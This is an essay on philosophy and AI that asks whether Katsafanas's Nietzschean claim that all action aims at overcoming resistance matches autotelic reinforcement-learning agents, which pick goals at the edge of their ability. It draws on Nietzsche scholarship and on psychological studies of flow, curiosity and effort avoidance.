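# Nietzschean constitutivism and open-ended learning: is overcoming resistance the aim of goal-generating AI?

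## What are constitutivism and self-directed learning agents?

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind agents because of what action or agency is. Its defenders try to show that anyone who acts takes on certain commitments, whatever they want. Paul Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, developed a version that draws on Friedrich Nietzsche. He argues that human action has a built-in aim of encountering and overcoming resistance, and that this aim gives every human agent reasons.

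Open-ended learning is a field of artificial intelligence research whose systems keep acquiring new skills instead of mastering one fixed task. Some of these systems generate their own goals, and their designers often steer them towards goals at the edge of their current ability. This looks like a machine version of the aim Katsafanas describes, overcoming resistance. Nobody seems to have examined the similarity in print, and a closer look at either his theory or the AI systems may show that it is only superficial.

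### Constitutive aims

Games are the standard example. Katsafanas explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018) that a person who plays chess must aim at checkmating the opponent, or at least at a draw. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try for either result is not playing chess. The player's aim also sets a standard for judging moves. A player has a reason to move the rook if that brings checkmate closer, and a reason to leave it alone if moving it puts checkmate at risk. This standard comes from the game itself and doesn't depend on outside considerations such as prize money or good manners.

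Checkmate is rarely a player's only aim. A player who sees a mate in two moves may pass it up to prolong the game and try a new strategy, and some people even play to lose. Katsafanas replies that the person who plays to lose is playing a more complex variant of chess, in which a further aim overrides the constitutive one. Describing that person simply as playing chess is true but leaves out what matters, like describing a job candidate in an interview as talking. The reply is reasonable for chess, where the rules and the point of the game are common knowledge. It is riskier as a general method, because a theorist who is free to redescribe every awkward case as a complex variant will never meet a counterexample.

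The example also depends on checkmate being a definite aim. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, distinguishes the formal object of an enterprise from its substantive object. "Winning" is the formal object of any competitive game, since the word just means succeeding in the competition, and a player who knew only that he had to win would not know what to do. Checkmate is the substantive object of chess and tells the player what to aim for. A constitutivist about action also needs a substantive aim, because "acting well" would be as uninformative as "winning".

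Katsafanas defines a constitutive aim in two parts. An activity A constitutively aims at a goal G if and only if:

(i) each instance of A aims at G, and

(ii) having G as an aim is part of what makes something an instance of A.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose every chess player in history had also hoped to enjoy the game. Enjoyment would then satisfy (i) but not (ii), because a bored player trying to force checkmate would still be playing chess.

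So far this only describes an activity. To get from the description to reasons, Katsafanas relies on a principle he calls Success: if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X, and so gives X normative reasons, that is, considerations that count in favour of acting one way or another. In a shorter survey, *Constitutivism*, he treats this as a general truth about aims. If Nolan aims at eating cake and Franny does not, then, other things being equal, Nolan has a reason that Franny lacks. Critics have objected that this makes reasons too easy to come by, since it seems odd that a person who aims at murder should thereby have a reason to commit it. Singh argues in *What's in an Aim?* that the principle presupposes the authority of norms, which a constitutivist ought to explain.

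If Success holds, Nolan can escape his reason to eat cake by dropping his aim, but no one can escape the reasons that come from a constitutive aim without giving up the activity. A chess player, for example, can stop caring about enjoyment and play on, but cannot stop aiming at checkmate (or a draw) without giving up the game. Katsafanas calls such reasons inescapable but adds that they need not be overriding. They are pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons, and he admits that in principle they could be weak enough to be outweighed every time.

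People can quit a game of chess, but they can stop acting only by, for example, falling asleep. If action itself had a constitutive aim, it would therefore give reasons to everyone who does anything intentionally, which is why the strategy is attractive. Katsafanas imagines a man, Allen, who has many motives for murdering his uncle and none against it. Internalists, who think a person's reasons depend on that person's motives, have trouble explaining why Allen has any reason to refrain. Externalists, who deny this dependence, can say that he does, but they then have to explain how a reason unconnected to his motives could move him. A constitutive aim could avoid both problems, because it is one of the agent's own aims and every agent must have it, though this leaves open whether any such aim would forbid the murder.

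An aim shared by all actions is hard to find. Chess has rules and a defined outcome, but brushing one's teeth, taking a nap and robbing a convenience store have no obvious purpose in common. A theorist can always build the desired conclusion into the starting definition. If driving is defined as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, then every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes obeying the law. A theory's conclusions are therefore more convincing when it assumes less about action at the outset.

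Katsafanas compares the three proposals that matter most here. David Velleman holds that action constitutively aims at self-understanding, meaning that agents aim to know what they are doing when they act. Christine Korsgaard holds that action has a constitutive principle, the categorical imperative, which is Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as laws for everyone. Katsafanas himself holds that action has two constitutive aims. One is agential activity, which means approving of one's action in a way that learning more about its motives would not undo. The other is encountering and overcoming resistance to one's ends.

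Velleman and Katsafanas start from an aim, so they have to prove something like Success to turn that aim into reasons. Korsgaard does not need this step because she starts from a principle, the categorical imperative, which is already a norm.

Nietzsche calls the aim of overcoming resistance the will to power, but power in this sense is not brute domination, as Silk notes in a review of Katsafanas's 2013 book, *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*. Resistance is whatever makes an end hard to reach for the agent pursuing it, and it need not involve other people. Katsafanas uses his own chapter as an example. He aims to write it, and to write it in a way that creates difficulties for him to overcome. He concedes that this is counterintuitive and defends it with a theory of drives, which are motives whose aim is a kind of activity, with particular objects serving as occasions for it.

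### A robot that chooses what to stack

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Consider a simulated robot arm at a table with five coloured blocks. At each step the simulation is in some state (the positions of the arm and the blocks), the program outputs an action (a small movement of the gripper), and the simulator works out the next state. A reward function then returns a number for that step. The policy is the part of the program that chooses actions, and training adjusts it so as to increase the total reward. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add up the rewards from time *t* onwards in a way that comes to

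$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r* with a subscript stands for the reward at that step. The discount factor γ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Researchers in the field call the learning program an "agent", a technical label that does not imply agency in the philosopher's sense.

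In the simplest set-up, an engineer writes a single reward function, which might return 1 when the red block is on the blue one and 0 otherwise, so the robot can learn only that task. A goal-conditioned policy removes this restriction by taking the current goal as an input alongside the state. From the same starting position, the arm can then reach for the red block under one goal and the green block under another. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code, such as the target coordinates of each block, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal, for instance by returning 1 once the blocks are within a small distance of their targets.

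A component called the goal generator proposes or selects the goals. Training runs in a loop. The simulator resets the table and the program reads the starting positions. The goal generator picks a goal, say the green block on top of the yellow one. The policy controls the arm for one attempt with that goal as its input, while the program stores each step in memory. Afterwards the program samples a batch of stored steps, computes their rewards with the goal's achievement function and updates the policy. More elaborate versions also update the goal codes, the achievement functions and the goal generator itself.

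The algorithm can also learn from failed attempts. If the arm drops the green block beside the yellow one, the algorithm can relabel the attempt as a success at a different goal, putting the green block where it landed. Colas and colleagues credit this technique, called hindsight learning, with much of the recent interest in goal-conditioned methods, because it lets a program learn from far fewer attempts.

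### Where the goals come from

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, sort learning agents by the origin of their goals:

- An **extrinsic** agent has a goal generation process outside it, as when the simulator hands the robot the task of putting red on blue.
- An **autotelic** agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) has a goal generation process that is fully internal to it.
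- A **teachable** agent has an internal goal generation process that other agents can influence. A person might build a tower in front of the robot, for example, after which its generator proposes towers more often.

Sigaud and colleagues allow an agent to fit both of the last two labels, though there is a slight tension between them because a generator that a teacher can influence is not obviously "fully internal".

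In the earlier survey, Colas and colleagues define "autotelic" more loosely. They apply the term to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers have fixed the goal codes, the range of possible goals and the achievement functions in advance. They also show that whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on where one draws its boundary. Agent57, a game-playing program, automatically selects a parameter at the start of each episode that sets the balance between two kinds of reward. Its creators did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that if one treats the parameter as a goal and counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its computation. Being autotelic in this sense therefore requires less than people usually mean when they call a person self-directed.

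In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) nevertheless propose to equate autonomy with autotelicity, although they trace the word "autonomous" to *autos* and *nomos*, meaning deciding on one's own rules. Choosing a goal is not obviously the same as giving oneself a rule, and a Kantian would insist that they are different.

Language models have widened the range of goals that a program can set itself, because a goal can now be any sentence. Nachkov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, work with language-model agents that propose their own tasks. They acknowledge that the agent's implementation or its system prompt (its standing instructions) always constrains the choice, even when the instruction is vague, such as to maximise its long-term creative impact. Other recent systems, according to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), have language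 models write training problems, then filter them with explicit measures of interestingness or with programs that check the answers. The block-stacking robot is much simpler than any of these, but it has the two parts that matter for the comparison, a policy and a goal generator.

### Open-endedness and the edge of ability

An autotelic agent is not necessarily open-ended. If the robot's generator only ever draws from the same six arrangements of blocks, the robot will master them and stop improving. Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended for an observer if, after any time *t*, it eventually produces something new from that observer's point of view. Because this condition applies again after each new item, the number of distinct items has no upper limit.

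The definition is deliberately minimal, and Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that trivial processes satisfy it. An undemanding observer would accept a program that sets itself the goal of counting to *N*, for ever larger *N*. The robot would also qualify if its goals were exact coordinates, since it could always aim to put a block slightly further left. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that observers might require substantial novelty, or that the process should generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals of one kind.

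Their definition does not require the agent to be able to learn anything from the new goals. A generator that proposed ever taller towers would keep producing new goals even after the robot had run out of blocks. Builders of these systems generally want a stronger form of open-endedness, in which the system keeps producing new and learnable goals, tasks or behaviours without a fixed end point.

That makes the choice of goals important. Suppose the robot can almost always put one block on another, completes a three-block tower in about half its attempts and has never managed five. It has most to gain from practising three-block towers, because more practice on pairs will teach it little and five-block towers give it no successes to learn from. Sigaud and colleagues likewise report that the most efficient training sequences draw goals from the frontier of what the agent has already achieved.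 Children seem to do something similar, as Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues describe them as avoiding long spells on goals that are too easy or too difficult. Engineers have devised various rules for locating this frontier, some of which reward the goal generator for finding it.

A generator trained in this way will skip goals that the robot can reach easily and pick ones at which it often fails. Katsafanas says something similar about people, who on his account want to meet some resistance in pursuing their ends. But his definition requires more than a similar pattern of choices. The aim has to be present in every action and be part of what makes it an action. As Singh points out, Katsafanas also takes an aim to be a goal of the agent's own, a motivational state directed at something the agent wants to attain. The robot's reward is a number in a training procedure, which an engineer chose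 and could replace. Is a reward for goals at the edge of the robot's ability an engineered version of Katsafanas's aim, or does it only produce similar behaviour?

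## Why does Katsafanas hold that all human action aims at overcoming resistance?

Katsafanas holds that drives move everyone who acts, and that a person moved by a drive looks for resistance to overcome, whatever else they are trying to do. Whether an engineer could give a machine this aim depends partly on how people come to have it.

Katsafanas explains drives by distinguishing their aims from their objects. The sex drive aims at sexual activity, and a particular person may be its object for a while. Because the aim stays the same when the object changes, no object ever completes the drive. A desire, as he describes it, ends once its result is achieved, so someone who wants to post a letter stops when the letter is in the box. His 2013 book adds that drives affect how things strike a person, much as food looks better to someone who hasn't eaten, and that a drive that has gone quiet will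 return.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Drives motivate all human actions.
2. A drive aims at a characteristic form of activity, and particular objects are only occasions for it.
3. So attaining an object never satisfies a drive for good.
4. A person moved by a drive therefore keeps seeking new objects on which to direct the activity.
5. New objects bring new resistance, so in seeking new objects the person seeks new resistance.
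6. So all drive-motivated actions share a higher-order aim of encountering and overcoming resistance.
7. So all human actions share this aim.

Suppose a drive to make music moves a violinist to learn a sonata. Once she can play it, the drive remains, and she picks up another piece that she can't yet play. The aim in step 6 is "higher-order" because it concerns how she pursues her other ends. She could not pursue resistance alone, since she meets resistance only when she is trying to do something else. Katsafanas has also called this aim "challenge-seeking", which may be the more natural name for what the violinist is doing.

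Katsafanas adds that continually searching for new objects is part of what it is to be motivated by a drive. Without this claim, the aim of overcoming resistance might be present in every drive-motivated action without being constitutive of it.

Step 5 is the least secure inference. A woman looking for a new flat knows she will meet a good deal of paperwork, but she doesn't aim at it. Similarly, someone who looks for new objects may not aim at the resistance that comes with them. Step 4 is also open to doubt, since the violinist could express her drive by playing the old sonata again every evening. Curiosity fits the argument better, because an answered question leaves nothing more to investigate. Some restlessness also has its source outside the person. A gardener weeds the same bed every spring because the weeds come back, which doesn't suggest that she would be disappointed if they stayed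 away.

### The idea of power in Nietzsche and Reginster

The missing support for step 5 comes from a particular reading of Nietzsche. Nietzsche never clearly defines power. Krch (2014) points out in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence* that scholars have taken it to mean a sense of one's effectiveness in the world, overcoming oneself, and imposing a new order on forces that lacked it, among other things. The Nietzsche scholar Bernard Reginster proposed in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) that power is the activity of overcoming resistance. On this reading, the greater the obstacle someone successfully engages, the more power they have. Katsafanas understands power in much the same way.

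Some of Nietzsche's published remarks fit this reading well. In *The Antichrist*, he describes happiness as "the feeling that power grows, that a resistance is overcome" (translated in Siemens 2018, *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance*). Reginster, however, relies mainly on unpublished notes, especially one from 1887 or 1888. In it Nietzsche attacks psychological hedonism, the view that people pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of pain for their own sake. He argues that all growth means striving against something that resists, and that such striving is unpleasant, so a creature that keeps seeking it must want something other than pleasure. He gives the example of trees in a jungle, which he says fight each other for power rather than happiness.

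This draws on Arthur Schopenhauer's account of suffering, in which the will suffers when an obstacle blocks its goal. If every action meets some obstacle, every action involves some suffering, but it doesn't follow that nobody acts for pleasure. Krch recalls Epicurus's view that people sensibly accept pain when a greater pleasure will follow, and a hedonist can explain every obstacle people accept in the same way.

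Reginster's use of the note has a similar gap. Even if all action meets resistance, people might overcome it only to reach some further goal, as a thief picks a lock to get the jewels. Reginster answers that this would erase Nietzsche's contrast between power and happiness. For Schopenhauer, happiness is the attainment of one's goal, so if power were also the attainment of the goal, the two would be the same. Krch replies that Nietzsche had his own view of pleasure, which accompanies success but is distinct from it. Nietzsche could therefore have regarded power as the original goal and still denied that people act for the sake of pleasure.

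Krch still thinks Reginster's conclusion is right and that the published works support it better than the notes do. In *Beyond Good and Evil* Nietzsche writes that a living thing seeks above all to "discharge its strength", and Krch equates this with overcoming resistance. He also reports Ivan Soll's objection that "power" ordinarily names a capacity and that Nietzsche is unlikely to have used it for an activity. Krch answers that Nietzsche already thought of the self in terms of activity, so the unusual usage has a basis in his philosophy.

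Katsafanas can better defend step 5 with the idea of discharging strength. Nietzsche claims in another note that a force can expend itself only on what resists it. If so, anyone who wants to be active for its own sake also wants something to be active against, and resistance is no longer a by-product like the paperwork. This argument is persuasive for wrestling or proving theorems, but less so for activities that someone can enjoy without exertion, which the drive theory is also supposed to cover.

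Reginster and Krch also differ over what kind of state the will to power is. According to a review of Reginster's book in the Denver Journal, he uses Schopenhauer's two-tiered account of willing to define it as a second-order desire, a desire about one's other desires. For example, a climber wants to reach the summit and also wants reaching it to be hard. Krch instead treats the will to power as a tendency that belongs to each drive separately. Katsafanas's argument is closer to Krch's version, since he derives the aim from the way drives work and adds no separate taste for difficulty. This is an advantage for a theory about all human action, because some people could easily lack such a taste, but nobody moved by drives could lack a feature that all drives have.

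Siemens's study of the word "resistance" in Nietzsche's writings complicates this account. In a note of 1888, Nietzsche calls a hindrance the stimulus of the will to power. His examples are tickling and sex, in which a quick series of small hindrances, each of them overcome, heightens the pleasure. But he distinguishes this from the displeasure of exhaustion, in which a person who lacks the strength to overcome an excessive resistance loses power by meeting it. Resistance therefore stimulates only those who can overcome it, and Nietzsche does not endorse every difficulty, however great.

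The other, more serious complication is that Nietzsche also describes the will to resistance as a consequence of the will to grow, because nothing grows without meeting obstacles. Siemens finds that in places Nietzsche separates active power from resistance altogether. On that view, a person could value growth and accept resistance only because it usually comes with growth, whereas Katsafanas's account requires people to aim at resistance as well.

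Miyasaki (2013), in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that Nietzsche's will to power is not an aim, a desire or a drive. Nietzsche denied that events happen for the sake of purposes and that there is a doer behind the deed. Miyasaki concludes that Nietzsche uses the will to power to describe events as active engagements with obstacles, not to explain them by what an agent is trying to achieve. If he is right, Nietzsche's texts cannot support the claim that agents aim at resistance.

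Nietzsche's texts probably can't settle whether he held this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* article notes that his remarks on psychology are aphoristic and scattered over many works, so any systematic theory of his drives is partly a reconstruction. Katsafanas doesn't need to settle the question. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the will to power*, follows him in setting it aside and asks whether the view is tenable.

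### Do drives explain what people do?

A review of Katsafanas's later book *The Nietzschean Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the conclusion "rather incredible". Much of the criticism concerns his theory of drives, on which the rest of his argument depends.

In 2016 Reginster, whose reading of power is very close to Katsafanas's, objected to Katsafanas's account of drives. He pointed out that Freud also distinguished a drive's aim from its object, but took the aim to be the removal of a stimulus. A hungry person can eat bread or rice, so the object can vary as Katsafanas says, but the aim is to end the hunger, and resistance only delays that. The aim/object distinction is therefore not enough to support Katsafanas's argument. He also needs the claim that a drive aims at its own activity, which Freud's drives do not.

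Katsafanas replied that Nietzsche's drives differ from Freud's and that hunger is not his model. Creative work would be a better model. In his 2013 book, he agrees with Nietzsche that creative people aim more at the process of creating than at the finished works. A painter who starts a new canvas as soon as the last one is dry does seem to want to keep painting.

The reply removes the conflict with Freud, since the two theories may use "drive" for different things. But people do eat because they are hungry, and eating is an action. If hunger is not a drive in Nietzsche's sense, step 1 is false unless some other drive motivates every meal. If it is, it has to aim at the activity of eating, which is hard to believe of someone who rushes through a sandwich between meetings. Katsafanas suggests in the book that the will to power changes how people pursue food, so that they look for variety instead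 of eating the same dish every day, and so meet more resistance. But people may also vary their meals because they get tired of the taste, an explanation Freud could have given too.

Critics have also argued that drives are unnecessary. Almost every theory of action already includes desires, or something that plays the same role, and Katsafanas accepts that desires exist. A theory that adds drives is more complicated, so it should explain something that desires leave unexplained. Katsafanas's own example, writing his chapter, can just as easily count against him. It would be odd to posit a drive whose object is academic writing when we can say that he wanted to write a paper and believed that sitting down at the desk would help.

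Katsafanas brings small actions under his theory by treating them as parts of larger ones. Nobody moves a pen across a page for the challenge of moving it, but the movement shares a causal history with the writing of a text. On his account, that makes it part of the writing, which may well be motivated by a drive. The principle is sensible, and most theories of action need something like it. But it doesn't show that the causal history begins with a drive, because it could equally well begin with a desire to finish the text.

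Katsafanas therefore needs a further claim, that drives generate all desires. Critics say he assumes this without argument, and they offer ordinary counterexamples. A person's wish to watch Tottenham Hotspur play might depend only on that person's surroundings and a general disposition to form desires. Someone who has read about Aristotle might want to contemplate the eternal ideas simply because he now has the concept of them.

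However, the critics' alternative also posits something besides desires, namely a disposition to form them. This disposition explains why people find something new to want after getting what they wanted, which is one of the things drives were meant to explain. But it doesn't require any aim at resistance, since a person may be disposed to form one desire after another and hope each time for an easy success. So even if the critics have to posit something rather like a drive, Katsafanas still has to show that it aims at its own activity.

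Katsafanas finds some support for this in Nietzsche's observation that no state of affairs gives people lasting satisfaction. *Nietzsche's "New Happiness"* (Reginster 2007) opens its discussion of boredom and the elusiveness of fulfilment with Stendhal's reaction to finally reaching Paris, where he had longed to go. Katsafanas concludes that satisfaction lies in the process of pursuing ends, and he cites psychological evidence that people are happiest with challenges suited to their abilities. At most, this shows that some processes satisfy people in a way that results do not. It leaves open whether every action is such a process, and a defender of desires can add that the satisfying processes may be attempts to fulfil desires that are hard to fulfil. None of this refutes the drive theory, but the case against step 1 is strong, because Katsafanas makes a claim about every human action and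 his arguments cover only some of them.

### Why a second aim?

Even if Katsafanas is right that the will to power operates in everything people do, a person who learned this might regard it as an affliction, like a tic. Katsafanas tries to rule out that response with his other constitutive aim, agential activity.

Katsafanas starts from the difference between deliberately spurning someone and avoiding them because of an unrecognised anxiety. People contribute something of their own in the first case but not in the second. He doesn't think they do this by stepping back from their motives and choosing, because motives also influence the reflection. A man may decide after careful thought that he is too busy to see an old friend, when envy of the friend has been steering his thoughts all along. Katsafanas therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to Locke and Kant, that reflection suspends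 the influence of motives, so that they can incline a person without forcing a decision.

Katsafanas therefore relies on stable approval instead. In full, his definition is that an agent is active in producing an action if and only if:

(a) the agent approves of the action, and

(b) further knowledge of the motives that led to it would not undermine this approval.

The man who avoids his friend meets condition (a). If he would be ashamed to learn about the envy, he fails (b), and his action is less active than he supposes. Katsafanas argues, on roughly Kantian grounds, that people who deliberate must regard themselves as free, which commits them to aiming at agential activity. This argument covers only reflective action, but the will to power is supposed to be present in unreflective action too.

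Each aim supplies something the other lacks. Agential activity doesn't determine what people should approve of, so a contented miser could achieve it as well as a saint. Power adds some content, because it counts against values that conflict with it. But if the will to power is among the motives of every action, agents can be active only if learning about it would not undermine their approval of what they are doing. Katsafanas concludes that people who aim at agential activity are committed to approving of the will to power.

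The argument has a gap, because having an aim doesn't guarantee achieving it. A pessimist could disapprove of endless striving, admit that it shapes everything he does, and conclude that he will never be fully active. That position would be miserable, and familiar to readers of Schopenhauer, but the argument doesn't show that it is incoherent.

Critics have also offered counterexamples to the definition itself:

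- A mugger shoots at a man and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits him. Full knowledge of what happened would not trouble the mugger, who got what he wanted, so he passes the test even though he succeeded by luck.
- A detached observer experiences her own thoughts and desires as things that merely happen inside her. She approves of what she does and would go on approving whatever she learned, yet she never seems to take part.
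- A preacher or politician has instilled certain values in a man, who approves of his actions in the light of them. His approval may be perfectly stable, but it is doubtful that he is in control.

The mugger case is the least damaging of the three. Katsafanas's definition concerns the motives that produce an action, and the ricochet affects only what happens after the shot. The critics have some basis for their complaint, because he presents agential activity as a general notion that includes control, and control over an action normally extends to carrying it out. Still, he could limit his claim to the origins of action without giving up much.

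The detached observer is harder to deal with. The definition requires the agent to approve but doesn't specify how she comes to approve, so the observer counts as active even if her approval is one more thing that happens to her. Katsafanas could require that she participate in the approval, but participation is what he set out to explain, so the definition would be circular.

Katsafanas might respond to the case of the man whose values come from a preacher by saying that people should test their values against the will to power. But he thinks religious ascetics' values conflict with power, and a successful ascetic appears to have more self-control than almost anyone. If the ascetic's values would fail the test, Katsafanas has to say, oddly, that the ascetic is less active than he looks. Katsafanas could answer that the ascetic controls each action but leaves his background ideology unexamined.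 Full activity would then require people to examine even their background ideology, which seems too much to ask for an action as simple as drinking a glass of water when thirsty.

These objections weaken the claim that agents must endorse the will to power once they know about it, but they don't affect the argument from drives, which doesn't rely on agential activity.

### How necessary is the aim?

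Step 1 is a claim about human beings, and human beings might have been different. Huddleston's article raised the question of whether there are possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which people act without seeking resistance.

Katsafanas distinguishes three grades of necessity and defends the middle one. He holds that power is constitutive of drive-motivated action, meaning that any action a drive motivates aims at power, in every possible world. A stronger claim would be that every agent must aim at power, whether or not drives motivate it. A weaker claim would be that people happen to seek resistance, much as they like sugar, with no deeper connection between the aim and the way they are motivated. It is an empirical matter that drives motivate human beings. He accepts in the 2013 book that people might have evolved without drives, and that different norms would then have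 applied to them.

Overcoming resistance therefore fits the definition of a constitutive aim only if we apply the definition to drive-motivated action. Such action can meet both conditions, since every instance has the aim and having it is part of what makes an action drive-motivated. Human action meets only the first condition, even if step 1 is true, because people who acted without drives would still be acting. So Katsafanas is speaking loosely when he writes that action has the constitutive aim of overcoming resistance. Strictly, drive-motivated action has that aim, and he further claims that all human action is drive-motivated.

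This makes the theory more modest and easier to defend. Katsafanas does not have to show that action without drives is inconceivable, so imagining such action does not refute him. He also keeps much of what he wanted, because if drives move all human beings, no one can escape the aim by deciding to want something else. But the theory now depends on step 1, so he needs evidence that drives are behind every human action. Evidence of a strong general tendency to enjoy challenges would not be enough.

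Katsafanas's two aims also differ in scope. He bases the aim of agential activity on what it is to deliberate, so any being that deliberates should have it, human or not. The aim of power applies only to beings with drives. A being could in principle reflect, form intentions and act on reasons without being moved by drives, and his argument gives no grounds to think it would seek resistance.

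## Do people seek resistance in everything they do?

In *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life* (2015), Katsafanas lists three features of the will to power and acknowledges that its presence in all human action is the most counterintuitive.

He restricts the claim. As Robertson explains in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (2017), people on this view seek only the resistance that belongs to what they are doing, and usually at a level they can cope with. Otherwise the theory would imply that they want to lose a limb to make everyday tasks harder. They also need not be aware of the aim. A violinist who picks a difficult sonata may believe that she simply likes the tune.

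Because the aim can be unconscious, we can't refute the claim by asking people what they are after, but we can look at what satisfies them and what they choose when they have an easier way to the same result. Katsafanas appeals to satisfaction. According to Luca Ferrero (2015), who reviewed Katsafanas's 2013 book in *Ethics*, the empirical evidence Katsafanas cites amounts to the claim that challenges satisfy people most when they are neither too easy nor beyond them. That claim leaves room for people to enjoy things without seeking a challenge in them. A climber may be most satisfied on a rock face and still take a hot bath afterwards just because she enjoys it.

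### Flow

The evidence, as Ferrero reports it, sounds much like research on flow, the state of absorption that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began describing in the 1970s. Lion's Roar's *The Man Who Found the Flow*, a magazine profile, lists eight elements of the experience. People in flow stop thinking about themselves, for instance, and hours may seem like minutes. Csikszentmihalyi's team interviewed thousands of people, and almost everyone who described the experience mentioned at least one of the eight elements, and often most of them.

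Csikszentmihalyi thought that flow depends on a balance between the challenge of an activity and the skill of the person doing it. A climber gets bored on a route far below her level and anxious on one far above it, and she is most likely to become absorbed in a route that is just hard enough to stretch her. Later versions of the theory add that challenge and skill must both be high. Someone who half-watches a comedy also has a balance of challenge and skill, but both are very low, so the later theory doesn't predict flow there. It therefore offers no support for Katsafanas's claim about undemanding actions.

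The evidence for the balance idea is mixed. A meta-analysis of 28 studies found a moderate correlation between challenge–skill balance and flow, and a smaller one between balance and intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake. The correlations were weaker at work and in education, and in studies that sampled people's experience at moments during the day. The evidence is therefore weaker in some of the ordinary settings that a theory of all human action has to cover.

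Correlations also don't show whether the balance causes the absorption. *Does skills-demands compatibility result in intrinsic motivation?* tested this in two experiments, one with a computer game and one with a knowledge task, and the results supported the balance hypothesis. Some researchers have also defined flow as a balance of challenge and skill, which makes it impossible to find one without the other. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, avoided this problem by measuring the components of the experience directly. Their three studies only partly supported the assumption that flow depends on balance, and the strength of the relationship varied with how important people thought the activity was.

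Even a perfect correlation would be about what people enjoy, whereas Katsafanas's thesis is about what they aim at. Csikszentmihalyi's research suggests that the two can differ. He and Judith LeFevre reported in 1989 that the working adults they studied had most of their flow experiences at work and few during leisure. Yet the same people were more motivated during leisure, whatever the quality of the experience, so they seem to have wanted leisure more even though work absorbed them more.

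### A shared source

Flow research also bears on the comparison with AI. Csikszentmihalyi used the word "autotelic" for experiences that people value for their own sake, and the AI researcher Luc Steels brought the word and the idea into robotics. In *The Autotelic Principle*, Steels (2004) proposed that a robot could motivate itself by keeping challenges in balance with its skills. He applies the same idea to human learners in *The Architecture of Flow*, where he contrasts the short thrill of a roller coaster with the lasting motivation that keeps a learner looking for new challenges and gets her through the difficult stretches.

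The later work on autotelic agents is less directly connected to flow. Colas and colleagues return to the Greek roots of "autotelic" and apply the word to systems that set their own goals, whether or not those goals are challenging. Still, developmental roboticists, who model how children acquire skills, regularly cite Csikszentmihalyi on optimal challenge, along with older psychological work on novelty, mild incongruity and the wish to affect one's surroundings.

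If Katsafanas did rely on flow research, his theory and the AI systems resemble each other partly because both draw on the same psychology, and their agreement is weak evidence for either. But Katsafanas reached his thesis mainly through Nietzsche and the theory of drives, and engineers have their own reason for choosing moderately difficult goals, since programs learn faster from them.

### What people choose to learn

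Experiments on curiosity come closer to testing Katsafanas's claim, because they record what people choose. In a 2021 study, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let almost 400 people choose freely among four learning games. The games differed in difficulty, and one was random, so nobody could learn it. Participants used their success rates to avoid the easy games. The models that best fitted their choices also included learning progress, the recent change in a person's success rate. Some AI systems use the same quantity to select goals.

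Gaia Molinaro and colleagues (2024) asked 175 people to repeatedly choose their own goals and learn how to reach them. They suspected that people respond to progress even before their results improve. For example, a cook who has worked out why her sauce keeps splitting knows she has made progress, although she hasn't yet made a better sauce. Using participants' choices and computational models, the researchers confirmed that this hidden progress influenced which goals people selected, though more for some people than for others.

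These results aren't fully independent of the research on autotelic agents either. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who co-wrote the survey of autotelic agents, also co-wrote both studies, and Cédric Colas co-wrote the second. The researchers were looking for something in people that they and others had already built into machines. The data are still new evidence, and the finding that people avoid easy games even when they aren't rewarded for it is probably the best experimental support Katsafanas has.

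However, neither experiment distinguishes wanting resistance from wanting to improve. Someone who already gets every answer right can't get better, so a person who wants to improve will leave the easy game even if she dislikes difficulty. She would also leave the random game, which offers plenty of resistance but no progress. Katsafanas can explain that choice too, since he says people want resistance they can overcome. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by offering two games in which people improve equally fast but one takes more effort. Katsafanas's theory predicts some attraction to the harder game, while a simple wish to improve gives no reason to prefer it.

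The setting also limits what these studies can show about action in general, because everyone was there to learn something and nobody could choose a routine activity, such as making tea, instead.

### What people do to avoid effort

Psychologists have long assumed that people take the less laborious of two routes to the same reward, a principle they sometimes call the law of less work. Most of the early evidence concerned physical effort. Wouter Kool and colleagues (2010) tested whether the law also holds for thinking, in six experiments that let people choose between more and less demanding options. In one version, participants drew numbers from two decks of cards. Depending on a number's colour, they judged either whether it was odd or even or whether it was above or below five. One deck switched between these two tasks far more often than the other, which made it more tiring to use.

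Kool and colleagues found that people tended to favour the less demanding option, even when they hadn't noticed that the options differed. Neither the wish to avoid mistakes nor the wish to save time fully explained the preference. The participants weren't trying to get better at anything, so this test doesn't quite separate resistance from improvement, but it does compare a harder and an easier way of doing much the same thing.

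Katsafanas could answer that the harder deck offers the wrong kind of difficulty. He admits in the 2015 article that putting stones in his shoes would give him plenty to overcome but would still seem pointless. Switching between two dull judgements may be equally pointless, and a participant who avoids it to save her energy for chess that evening would not contradict his theory. This is a fair answer to Kool's experiments taken alone. But the theory is meant to cover everything people do, and much of ordinary life, such as filling in forms and emptying dishwashers, is no more interesting than sorting cards.

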